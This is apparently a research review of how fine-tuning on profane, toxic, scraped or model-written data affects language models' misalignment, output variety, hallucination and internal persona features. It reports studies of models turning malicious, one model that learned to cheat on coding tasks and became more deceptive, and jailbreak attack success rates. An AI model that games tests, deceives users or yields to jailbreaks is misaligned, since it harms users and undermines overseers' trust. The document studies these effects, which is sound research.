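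This only partly answers the objection. The non-dual model responded to the test questions in the same mystical style, explaining, for example, that all wishes come from a sense of lack. A judge will rate such answers as harmless almost regardless of what else the training did to the model. The training answers were also unhelpful, since they didn't tell the cat owner what to buy. Starting loss is only a rough guide to how far training moves the weights, because that also depends on how consistent the examples are and how low the loss ends up. A better test would train models on several sets of equally improbable answers, some crude and some merely strange, with several random seeds for each.

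Some evidence also suggests that familiarity matters. *Some Generalizations of Emergent Misalignment*, a class project at Harvard, found in preliminary experiments that training models on their own regenerated answers improved both alignment and coherence, while training them on other models' answers did harm. This result fits the objection, because a model's own answers have a low loss from the start. Bostock's control answers came from Claude, so they were somewhat unfamiliar to GPT-4.1-nano too.

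### Accurate answers full of swearing

In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, Hunter (2025) tested a change of style with a larger dataset. Hunter had a model answer requests for information about randomly chosen Wikipedia topics, then had another model add frequent swearing without changing the facts. Two models reviewed the results and rejected any that insulted the reader, added speculation or demeaned a group of people. About 2,000 answers passed both reviews. Hunter fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on these answers and another on the original polite versions.

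The control isn't perfectly matched, because Hunter trained it on the full set of polite answers, including those whose profane versions had failed the reviews. Hunter doubts that this made a practical difference, and it seems unlikely to explain the large change in the profane model's behaviour.

Scoring was a bigger problem. The usual judge gave low alignment scores to profane answers that Hunter considered harmless. One of them, a crude but friendly description of the Svalbard seed vault, scored 10 out of 100. Hunter switched to another judge and told it not to count profanity as misalignment. Hunter then checked the new judge on 500 random examples from the polite answers, the accepted profane ones and the rejected ones. It still marked down swearing, though less severely, and the remaining bias mostly affected answers whose overall tone was gruff or sassy.

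Hunter then read the 75 answers that the judge had rated as most misaligned. Only 10 were clearly malicious, and 2 more were selfish but not malicious. On this reading, the other 63, or 84 percent of the 75, were false alarms. The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. The count of 10 isn't a misalignment rate, because it covers only the worst-rated answers. It also depends mainly on Hunter's own judgement, although family members spot-checked ten of the verdicts.

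The profane model's answers also differed from those of models trained on insecure code. It was rude to users, and some of its answers made less sense. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. In one of the nastier answers, it responded to the offer of a wish by demanding help to track down a woman who had left. Hunter describes such answers as closer to those of an unpleasant person than to the cartoonish evil in other experiments, and thinks the model had adopted the character of someone who swears a lot. This fits the account of Wang and colleagues, who traced emergent misalignment to personas inside the model.

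A later draft by Hunter, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, compares the profane model with other misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For each model, Hunter estimated the direction in its internal activations associated with misaligned behaviour. The average direction for two models trained on bad medical advice was about 100 degrees from the average for the profane model and one trained on malicious data. Unrelated directions are 90 degrees apart, so swearing and bad medical advice seem to have changed the model in different ways. But the directions for the profane and malicious models had a similarity of 0.41, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, which is slight evidence that the profane model is more than just rude.

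Hunter confirmed in a discussion thread, *megasilverfist's Shortform*, that the comparison used only one training run per dataset, apart from the two medical models. A commenter there recalled that runs with different seeds can vary considerably. Hunter replied that the two medical models were nearly identical even though different groups had trained them. This is good evidence that the medical result is repeatable, but the profane model has no second run to compare it with.

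### Unusual style without rudeness

Hunter's draft also lists a model fine-tuned on answers in African American Vernacular English as aligned, along with the control, but doesn't give their misalignment rates. If the result holds, it suggests that an unfamiliar style isn't enough to cause harm, and that the swearing mattered because it was rude or hostile.

*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a class project at Georgia Tech, tested even more superficial changes. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 16,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF, either unmodified or with one change: all capitals, all lower case, no punctuation, all spacing reduced to single spaces, or Reddit's quotation marker at the start of each answer. They then asked the models 48 questions, 15 times each. None of the changes produced significantly more misalignment than the unmodified answers.

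This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even the preferred answers in HH-RLHF can be harmful, and the model trained on the unmodified set already misbehaved. Any effect of capitals or missing punctuation would have had to show up on top of that harm. The researchers concluded that HH-RLHF was the wrong dataset for the question. The result does agree with Li and Sen's finding that surface errors have little effect on task accuracy.

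The same project trained Qwen3-4B on fantasy stories, and the model drifted into fiction when users asked serious questions. The usual judge counted many of these answers as misaligned. After the researchers told the judge what the training data was and asked it to look for a broader change of character, only traces of misalignment remained. An odd dataset can raise the measured misalignment rate just because the model carries the data's style into the wrong setting. This isn't a change of values, though it may still annoy or even endanger users.

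### Unpopular tastes

The best evidence that harmless content can cause emergent misalignment comes from *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025). Models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music. To test whether the reverse also held, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer open-ended questions about taste with unpopular preferences. The data contained no harmful advice, and the answers didn't go against the user's wishes, since the questions had no right answer.

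The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time on the evaluations from the original study. This rate is well above the 1 to 2 percent that Evans attributes to harmless fine-tuning, and about a third of GPT-4.1's rate after training on insecure code.

Woodruff's control used popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly. It caused notably less misalignment, so the habit of stating a preference can't explain most of the effect. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when Woodruff had the assistant express them mildly and explain them in longer answers. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The second model, matched control and several variations of the data make this considerably stronger evidence than Bostock's experiment or Hunter's.

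However, Woodruff generated the preferences by starting from tastes that misaligned models had expressed and asking Claude 4 Sonnet for more of the same kind. A dataset of ordinary eccentric opinions might do less harm. The starting-loss objection may also apply, since an assistant model was probably more likely to express popular preferences before fine-tuning, and Woodruff doesn't report the starting losses. But the effect persisted with the longer answers, which probably had a lower average loss because most of the words in an explanation are ordinary. This is slight evidence against the objection.

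A commenter suggested that the model might have learned to say unpopular things in general. Many of the answers that count as misaligned, such as advice to sell fake designer handbags, are unpopular as well as wrong. The commenter proposed testing this with questions where the more helpful answer is the unpopular one, such as whether people should follow their passion in choosing a career. A model that had learned to be unpopular would argue against doing so, while a malicious one might recommend it. Woodruff's results can't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference may not matter much to someone deploying the model, because bad advice can hurt a user either way.

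Tastes can also suggest a particular speaker. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Evans discussed an experiment in which his team added 90 harmless biographical facts to a model's training data, such as a favourite soup and composer, that all matched Adolf Hitler. The trained model began to identify as him. The researchers chose the facts to fit one person, which unfiltered data would rarely do by accident. But the experiment makes it more plausible that a set of individually harmless preferences can shift a model towards a different character.

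Bostock, Hunter and Woodruff all used questions from the original study, many of them very short. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that making such prompts longer substantially changed the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 7B and 32B. Their comparisons with controls are therefore more informative than the misalignment rates, which may be quite different for the longer requests that users send.

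### Posts from 4chan in pretraining

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied text with toxic content as well as crude wording. They found that including some toxic text in pretraining can make a model's toxicity easier to remove later.

Their explanation starts from the way networks represent concepts. A language model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

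$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of concept $i$. Entanglement is 0 when the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it lies on the same line as another. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with one for, say, medical vocabulary, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's medical writing. In a small network with four dimensions and twelve features, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added training data for it. They predicted that toxicity would likewise be less entangled in a model trained on more toxic text.

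To test this, they pretrained Olmo-1B, a small open model, from scratch on C4 web pages and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent. They kept the amount of C4 text the same in every run, so any change had to come from the added posts rather than a loss of clean text. They trained on each mixture twice, with different random seeds.

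They first checked how well simple classifiers could recognise toxic text from the activations of each attention head, one of the parallel units within a layer. With 25 percent 4chan data, the average accuracy rose by only about 1 point, but more heads yielded especially accurate classifiers. Those heads matter most for the next step, steering, in which the researchers shifted the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote. They used small, medium and large shifts.

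The table compares a model pretrained only on C4 with one whose data included 10 percent 4chan posts. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective API, an automatic rating tool. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are collections of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means the method did more damage to the model's general language ability.

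| Method | ToxiGen, clean → 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean → 10% 4chan | Language loss, clean → 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 → 49.5 | 31.2 → 46.1 | 2.60 → 2.62 |
| Prompt that asks for respectful text | 32.1 → 29.1 | 31.0 → 24.8 | 2.62 → 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 → 16.3 | 24.8 → 20.1 | 2.63 → 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 → 8.2 | 20.4 → 14.3 | 2.72 → 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 → 2.6 | 13.3 → 7.1 | 2.88 → 3.23 |

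Without steering, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to about 10 percent. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the model trained only on clean data. Li and colleagues suggest 10 percent only for their small model and dataset, and advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model's language more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one did about the same damage, with losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

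The drop in toxicity also depends on the post-training method. With 10 percent 4chan data, DPO lowered the ToxiGen score from 38.9 to 27.5 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.7 to 13.0, while supervised fine-tuning lowered each by only about 2 points.

The evidence for better resistance to deliberate attacks was weaker. Li and colleagues used an automated method to search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 80 percent of the time on the clean model and 82 percent on the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

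### Why this doesn't justify fine-tuning an assistant on toxic text

Li and colleagues added the toxic text before suppressing toxicity, whereas someone who fine-tunes a finished assistant on forum posts adds it afterwards. The closest match to that situation in the table is the row with no steering, where 4chan posts raised toxicity by 8 points on one test and 15 on the other.

The 4chan posts couldn't weaken any refusals in Olmo-1B, because it was a new model that hadn't been trained to refuse. A finished assistant has been, and further training can weaken its refusals. Xing and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, which had trained refusals, gave more harmful answers after further pretraining even on C4, the clean text in Li and colleagues' experiment. A low toxicity score also doesn't guarantee safety. Perspective API rates the language of an answer, not the harm that someone could do with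 it, so polite instructions for a crime can score low.

The possible benefit is probably also smaller for an assistant. Olmo-1B was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, so without 4chan data it had little toxic language to learn from. Current models train on trillions of tokens from much more varied sources and have probably already learned to recognise toxicity well. A few million more tokens of insults seem unlikely to make their representation of toxicity much cleaner, although nobody appears to have measured this.

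The proportions differ too. At least three-quarters of the pretraining text came from C4, while a scraped forum dataset may contain no clean text at all. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't predict the behaviour of published assistants fine-tuned on 4chan posts.

To use their finding, a developer would have to mix toxic text into a base model's training data and then carry out the full safety training. Fine-tuning an assistant on toxic posts and then training it on some instruction examples wouldn't be equivalent. That kind of repair only partly worked on the Llama model that Xing and colleagues had trained on junk posts.

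## Effects on the variety and factual reliability of outputs

A fine-tuned model that still refuses harmful requests may give nearly the same answer every time, or make false claims more often. Unfiltered human text is more varied and less accurate than the text companies use to train assistants, so fine-tuning on it could plausibly make a model's answers more varied and less accurate too.

### Measuring variety

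The simplest measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number of sequences. Suppose a user asks three times what to do this afternoon, and a model answers "go for a walk", "go for a swim" and "read a book". These answers contain eight two-word sequences, six of them different, because "go for" and "for a" each appear twice. Distinct-2 is therefore 6/8, or 0.75.

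If the answers were "go for a walk", "take a stroll" and "stretch your legs outside", all eight sequences would be different and distinct-2 would be 1.0, even though all three suggest the same thing. To compare meanings, researchers use a second model to turn each answer into a vector $e_i$, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings point in similar directions. For $k$ answers to one prompt, the embedding distance is the average over all pairs:

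$$D = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr)$$

Two other measures require sorting the answers into categories, such as the book that each one recommends. If $p_a$ is the share of answers in category $a$, the entropy $H$ and the effective number of answers $N$ are

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a, \qquad N = \frac{1}{\sum_a p_a^2}$$

The sum in the second formula is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match. A model that recommends one book 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent has an effective number of about 1.5. An even split would give 2.

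None of these measures shows whether the answers make sense, so researchers need to check coherence too. Three strings of random words would also score 1.0 on distinct-2, so a badly damaged model can look creative.

### How assistant training narrows answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared versions of LLaMA 7B trained to summarise Reddit posts or follow instructions. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than models with only supervised fine-tuning, although they performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike.

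Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that supervised fine-tuning can also cause most of the loss of output variety. They tested three versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks after each stage of post-training. The table gives the change in embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
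|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, which probably explains its large loss of variety at the first stage. The Instruct version started from this less varied Think model and trained on 2.2 million examples from more sources. That restored about 40 percent of the lost variety, but DPO then removed nearly all of the gain.

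The narrowing affected meaning much more than wording. In story writing, Think's embedding distance, which measures variety in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while length-corrected distinct-n, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A judge preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time, so readers would get better stories that are more alike.

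Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83 percent of the drop remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38 percent remained.

The answers a model gives most often may come from pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for metaphors about time. When the prompt opened with a cheerful assistant's greeting, 87 percent of the metaphors compared time to a river. With a plainer prompt, the comparisons were much more varied. They then fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, and the model did not adopt that comparison.

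One study concludes that fine-tuning can amplify a model's existing preferences but not introduce new ones. Its own repetition test contradicts the second claim, because five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough for the model to learn it. Scraped data often contains reposts and copied jokes, so it could easily supply that many copies.

The chat format also makes answers less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct complete short stories. With the same weights, the embedding distance between its completions was 0.19 with the usual markers around the user's message and 0.38 without them. But in a smaller model that the researchers tuned themselves, leaving out the markers lowered the quality of the answers.

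### Whether human text widens the range again

Supervised fine-tuning should move a model's variety towards that of its training data, whether this means more variety or less. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a limit on how far apart the two can be. If $C$ is the probability that two answers to one prompt match, $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's, then

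$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The quantity under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here equals the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible loss. If the gap is 0.01, the two matching probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that predicts varied human answers almost perfectly must therefore give varied answers itself, but a small dataset may not be enough to train such a model.

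One study trained four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked the model to choose one of the listed answers. Before training, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the match rates of all four models were within 10 percent of the human rate on every survey. Training on fewer examples could make answers less varied. Qwen3.5-2B started near the human rate, but early in training its answers to one survey matched 2.2 times as often as people's.

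This is good evidence that human data can restore variety on the task it covers. However, Skobelev and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of multiple-choice question it had trained on, and a multiple-choice test can't detect rambling. Training on raw posts might affect an assistant's open-ended answers quite differently.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, addressed the question more directly by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on either the human-written answers in Dolly or model-written answers to the same prompts. The table gives their results for the 8B model.

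| Measure | Before tuning | Human answers | Its own answers | Four models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word variety within an answer | 75.1 | 76.6 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Word variety between answers | 55.1 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| Embedding distance | 0.955 | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| Quality on harmful requests (1–5) | 4.95 | 2.79 | 4.92 | 4.93 |
| Clearly harmful answers | 1.3% | 47.2% | 3.9% | 2.1% |

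Human answers made the wording slightly more varied within each answer but less varied between answers. In the 70B model, variety between answers rose from 58.4 to 61.5. The differences in meaning weren't statistically significant for either model. The comparisons between answers all used different prompts, so they don't show whether a user who repeated a question would get more varied replies.

The losses were larger than the gains. Quality scores fell sharply, but they are an imperfect measure of coherence because the judge scored only answers to harmful requests and evidently gave high marks to well-written refusals. The human answers were also short, with a median of 44 tokens compared with 183 for the model's own, so the judge may partly have penalised brevity. Their length may also help explain the damage to safety, since very short answers can weaken refusals. The safety advantage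 of model-written data disappeared when the researchers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. With jailbreaks, 54 percent of answers were clearly harmful after training on human data and 66 percent after training on the model's own answers.

Yun and colleagues tested text closer to a raw scrape by tuning Llama 3.2 3B on a mixture that was one-third ordinary text without prompts or answers. The embedding distance between its story endings rose only from 0.38 to 0.41, and its book recommendations became less varied. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 16.5 to 11.0 percent.

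No published study appears to have fine-tuned a finished assistant on raw forum posts or chat logs and then measured both the variety and the coherence of its answers. Developers who want more variety have more direct options. For example, in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) restored selected layers of assistant models to their pretrained weights, which made the answers more varied while keeping their quality high.

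### Model collapse

Recently scraped text contains chatbot answers, which tend to be less varied than human writing. If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the models can gradually lose the range of the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) described this process, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

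Rare cases disappear first because each model learns from a limited sample. Suppose one person in 1,000 would give a certain answer, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes 1,000 answers to train the next model. The probability that the rare answer never appears is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model copies the frequencies in its training data exactly, an answer that has dropped out can't come back. One that survives faces a similar risk in every later round, so about 84 percent of such answers would be gone after ten rounds. An answer that one person in ten gives would almost certainly last ten rounds, but a single answer would eventually replace all the others. Real models also introduce errors because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible fit.

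Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a very small model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity on real articles from 115 to 34. For each 64-token block of the training text, the fine-tuned model then generated the next 64 tokens. The researchers used these outputs, which formed a dataset of the same size as the original, to train the next model.

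Later models predicted real articles less well when their training data included none of the original text. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of 20 to 28 points or a rise from 20 to 28. Performance fell only slightly when the training data in every round included a random 10 percent of the original text. Those runs also used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not account for the whole difference. Most of the later models' output became more predictable, but some of it became very strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

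Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the collapse, because beam search looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out rare wording even before any sampling error. Ordinary chatbot text is sampled randomly and should lose rare cases more slowly.

Later papers disagree about how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data reduces collapse in several simple kinds of model. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a contrary result that collapse persists despite mixing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed shares of human data may be too little, and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed. Part of the disagreement may come from terminology, since Schaffelder and Gatt note that researchers define model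 collapse inconsistently. A model can retain most of the variety in its outputs and still be worse than one trained only on human text.

For someone who fine-tunes a model once on scraped data, the smaller effects of a single round matter more. In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiments, training Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers raised its perplexity on human answers from 8.3 to 11.0, while training on answers from four models lowered it to 6.9. Mixed chatbot text may therefore do less harm than text from a single model, but it still isn't equivalent to human data. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that models trained on model-written data did worse at question answering and story completion than models trained on real data, even when the model-written data was more diverse.

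### New facts and hallucination

Accurate text can also make a model less reliable if it contains facts that the model hasn't learned. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned models to answer factual questions from memory and varied the share of examples that contained new facts. The models learned these examples much more slowly than examples that matched their existing knowledge. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate (here, to give false answers) rose linearly.

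*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on data that included new facts with one fine-tuned only on facts it already knew. The first model learned the question format in one or two passes over the data, and its accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data reached 93 percent. That accuracy fell by about 15 points as the model began to learn the new facts. The second model showed no such drop, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause.

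There are at least two possible mechanisms. New facts may interfere with old ones. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on facts about new people quickly lost what it had learned about other people in pretraining, and that mixing the old material back in only partly prevented this. The model may also apply new facts too widely. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises research in which names that a model had just learned as answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

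This means that removing false statements from unfiltered data wouldn't be enough. Forum threads are full of true details about local events, obscure products and private individuals that no model is likely to have learned already. False claims may have a similar effect, since many will also be new to the model. But these experiments used question-and-answer data, and facts in long threads may have different effects. Because models learn new facts slowly, a single pass over the data should do less damage than several.

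### Persona-model collapse

Language models can answer in the voice of many characters. Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to a shift towards a malicious character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) tested whether misaligned fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell its characters apart and play them consistently.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' study, and trained a control version of each on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, including a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 items about morality from 0 to 5 as each one. They asked each question ten times at a low temperature, so a stable character should have given nearly the same rating each time.

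The characters' ratings became more extreme and less consistent after fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its ratings before fine-tuning, 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code and 73 percent after insecure code. Consistency was measured as robustness, $1/\bar\sigma$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the ten repeated ratings. Robustness fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and by 60 percent after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning on code of either kind.

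Fine-tuning on insecure code did cause larger swings in ratings. GPT-4o's repeated ratings differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after fine-tuning on secure code and none before fine-tuning. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain this, since none of the four models got detectably worse at MMLU and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

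The evidence that the characters blurred together is weaker. Blurring should have made their average ratings more alike, but the differences between them grew by 70 percent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code. Costa and Vicente argue that the characters became cruder, and looked for signs of this in the activations of Qwen3. They calculated the effective number of directions along which the characters differed, using the same formula as for the effective number of answers. In the final layer, this number fell by 10.5 percent after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than in the control. Averaged over all 94 layers, it fell by only half a percentage point more than in the control.

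Qwen3 is also a poor model for this comparison because its coherence on open questions fell sharply even in the control, from 99 to 46 after training on secure code, compared with 51 after insecure code. The results for GPT-4o are more convincing because its coherence stayed above 95 after either kind of training.

Bad advice had a smaller effect than insecure code, possibly because the researchers used a lower learning rate. In two Qwen models, robustness fell by 38 to 47 percent after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and by 26 percent after training on good medical advice. The researchers didn't test ordinary noisy data. If such data made a model's characters less stable, the inconsistent answers would register as an improvement on most of the variety measures above.

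## Evidence from inside the model

A test that samples a few hundred answers can miss rare misbehaviour, and the same bad answer can have several possible causes. Some researchers therefore also examine the numbers that a fine-tuned model computes while it generates text.

### Activations, persona vectors and steering

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. The residual stream, the main path that carries these numbers from layer to layer, is 5,120 numbers wide in Qwen-14B (Soligo, 2025). The further the activations lie along the direction that represents a concept, the more strongly that concept tends to show in the text.

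A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait. To find one, researchers take the mean activation over answers that show the trait and subtract the mean over answers that don't:

$$v^{(\ell)} = \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{trait}} - \bar h^{(\ell)}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes the steps for finding an altruism vector in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same questions, one meant to be altruistic and one not, and GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100. They kept a pair only if the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens in each answer.

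The resulting vector might only accompany the trait without affecting it. Steering tests this by adding a multiple of the vector to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If a positive $\alpha$ brings out the trait and a negative one suppresses it, the direction has a causal effect. A large $\alpha$ can make any model's output incoherent, so a good experiment should limit incoherence and include steering with random directions as a control.

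*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarises earlier work that found persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Training data and prompts shifted models along the same vectors, so developers can use these vectors to screen data before training.

Unlike persona vectors, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require a researcher to choose the trait in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most.

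### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They compared each feature's average activation on their 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They steered with the 1,000 features of most interest and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent. Steering with any one of the ten could make the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering against them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

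The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text it activates most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chat logs on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Steering towards it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction, such as satirical articles full of reckless advice.

The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a satire feature did. No fine-tuned model's behaviour matched the effects of any single feature, so "the model became evil" is too simple a description.

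The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the code or health data was bad, even though the score on the main misalignment test was still zero. The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

This is promising as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues selected the feature using models they already knew to be misaligned. When they searched again using only activations on the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased most. Someone who didn't know what to look for would have had to pick these four out of the 100.

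The results for human-written data are the most relevant to ordinary noise. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on maths solutions with naturally occurring errors, vulnerable code from public repositories and flawed question-and-answer data. After they excluded models that had become too incoherent, fewer than 1 percent of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. Flawed data caused slightly more misalignment than good human data, but not consistently.

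In another test, GPT-4o rewrote some of the human answers, changing them as little as possible. Many of the changes were barely noticeable, yet models trained on the rewritten answers were more coherent and less misaligned than models trained on the originals. Unfamiliar human wording therefore seems to have caused much of the damage, whether or not the answers were correct.

### Persona features in open models

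In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in four open models. They fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and trained matched controls on good answers. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned responses to the eight standard questions between 17 and 35 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.5 percent for the controls.

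Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the features that had changed most and chose 126 to steer with, of which only 25 caused misalignment. Steering with the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with 35 percent after fine-tuning the same model. That result is an outlier, since the best features in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B reached 35, 25 and 16 percent respectively.

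As a control, they steered with random features from the same pool. The highest coherent misalignment rate for each random feature averaged at most 0.2 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for the chosen features. They report this comparison for the three smaller models but not for Gemma 3, the source of the 62 percent figure.

To find out what kind of text these features represent, the researchers ran one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, through the models. They ranked the documents by how strongly each one activated each of 23 harmful features. The top results included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and pages about getting around restrictions. Sarcasm features responded to mockery on almost any subject, often in blogs and opinion posts. A scrape of online arguments could therefore activate such features without containing any harmful instructions.

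This method is a weak form of data attribution, because it identifies text that activates a feature in the trained model, which isn't necessarily the text that created the feature. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues used a sample from Olmo 3's data.

### Whether human-written text is enough

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning on the top documents would cause misalignment. To turn each document into a chat example, they had Llama 3.1 8B write a matching user prompt and told GPT-4o-mini to remove web clutter while preserving the content and tone. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also wrote new prompts and answers inspired by the same documents. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples.

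| Training answers | Learning rate | Misaligned | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.00001 | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Model-written | 0.00001 | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| Human-written | 0.0001 | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written | 0.0001 | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The paper concludes that human-written documents don't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but model-written examples based on them do. Content also mattered, because model-written examples based on random documents led to only 4.0 percent misalignment at the higher learning rate.

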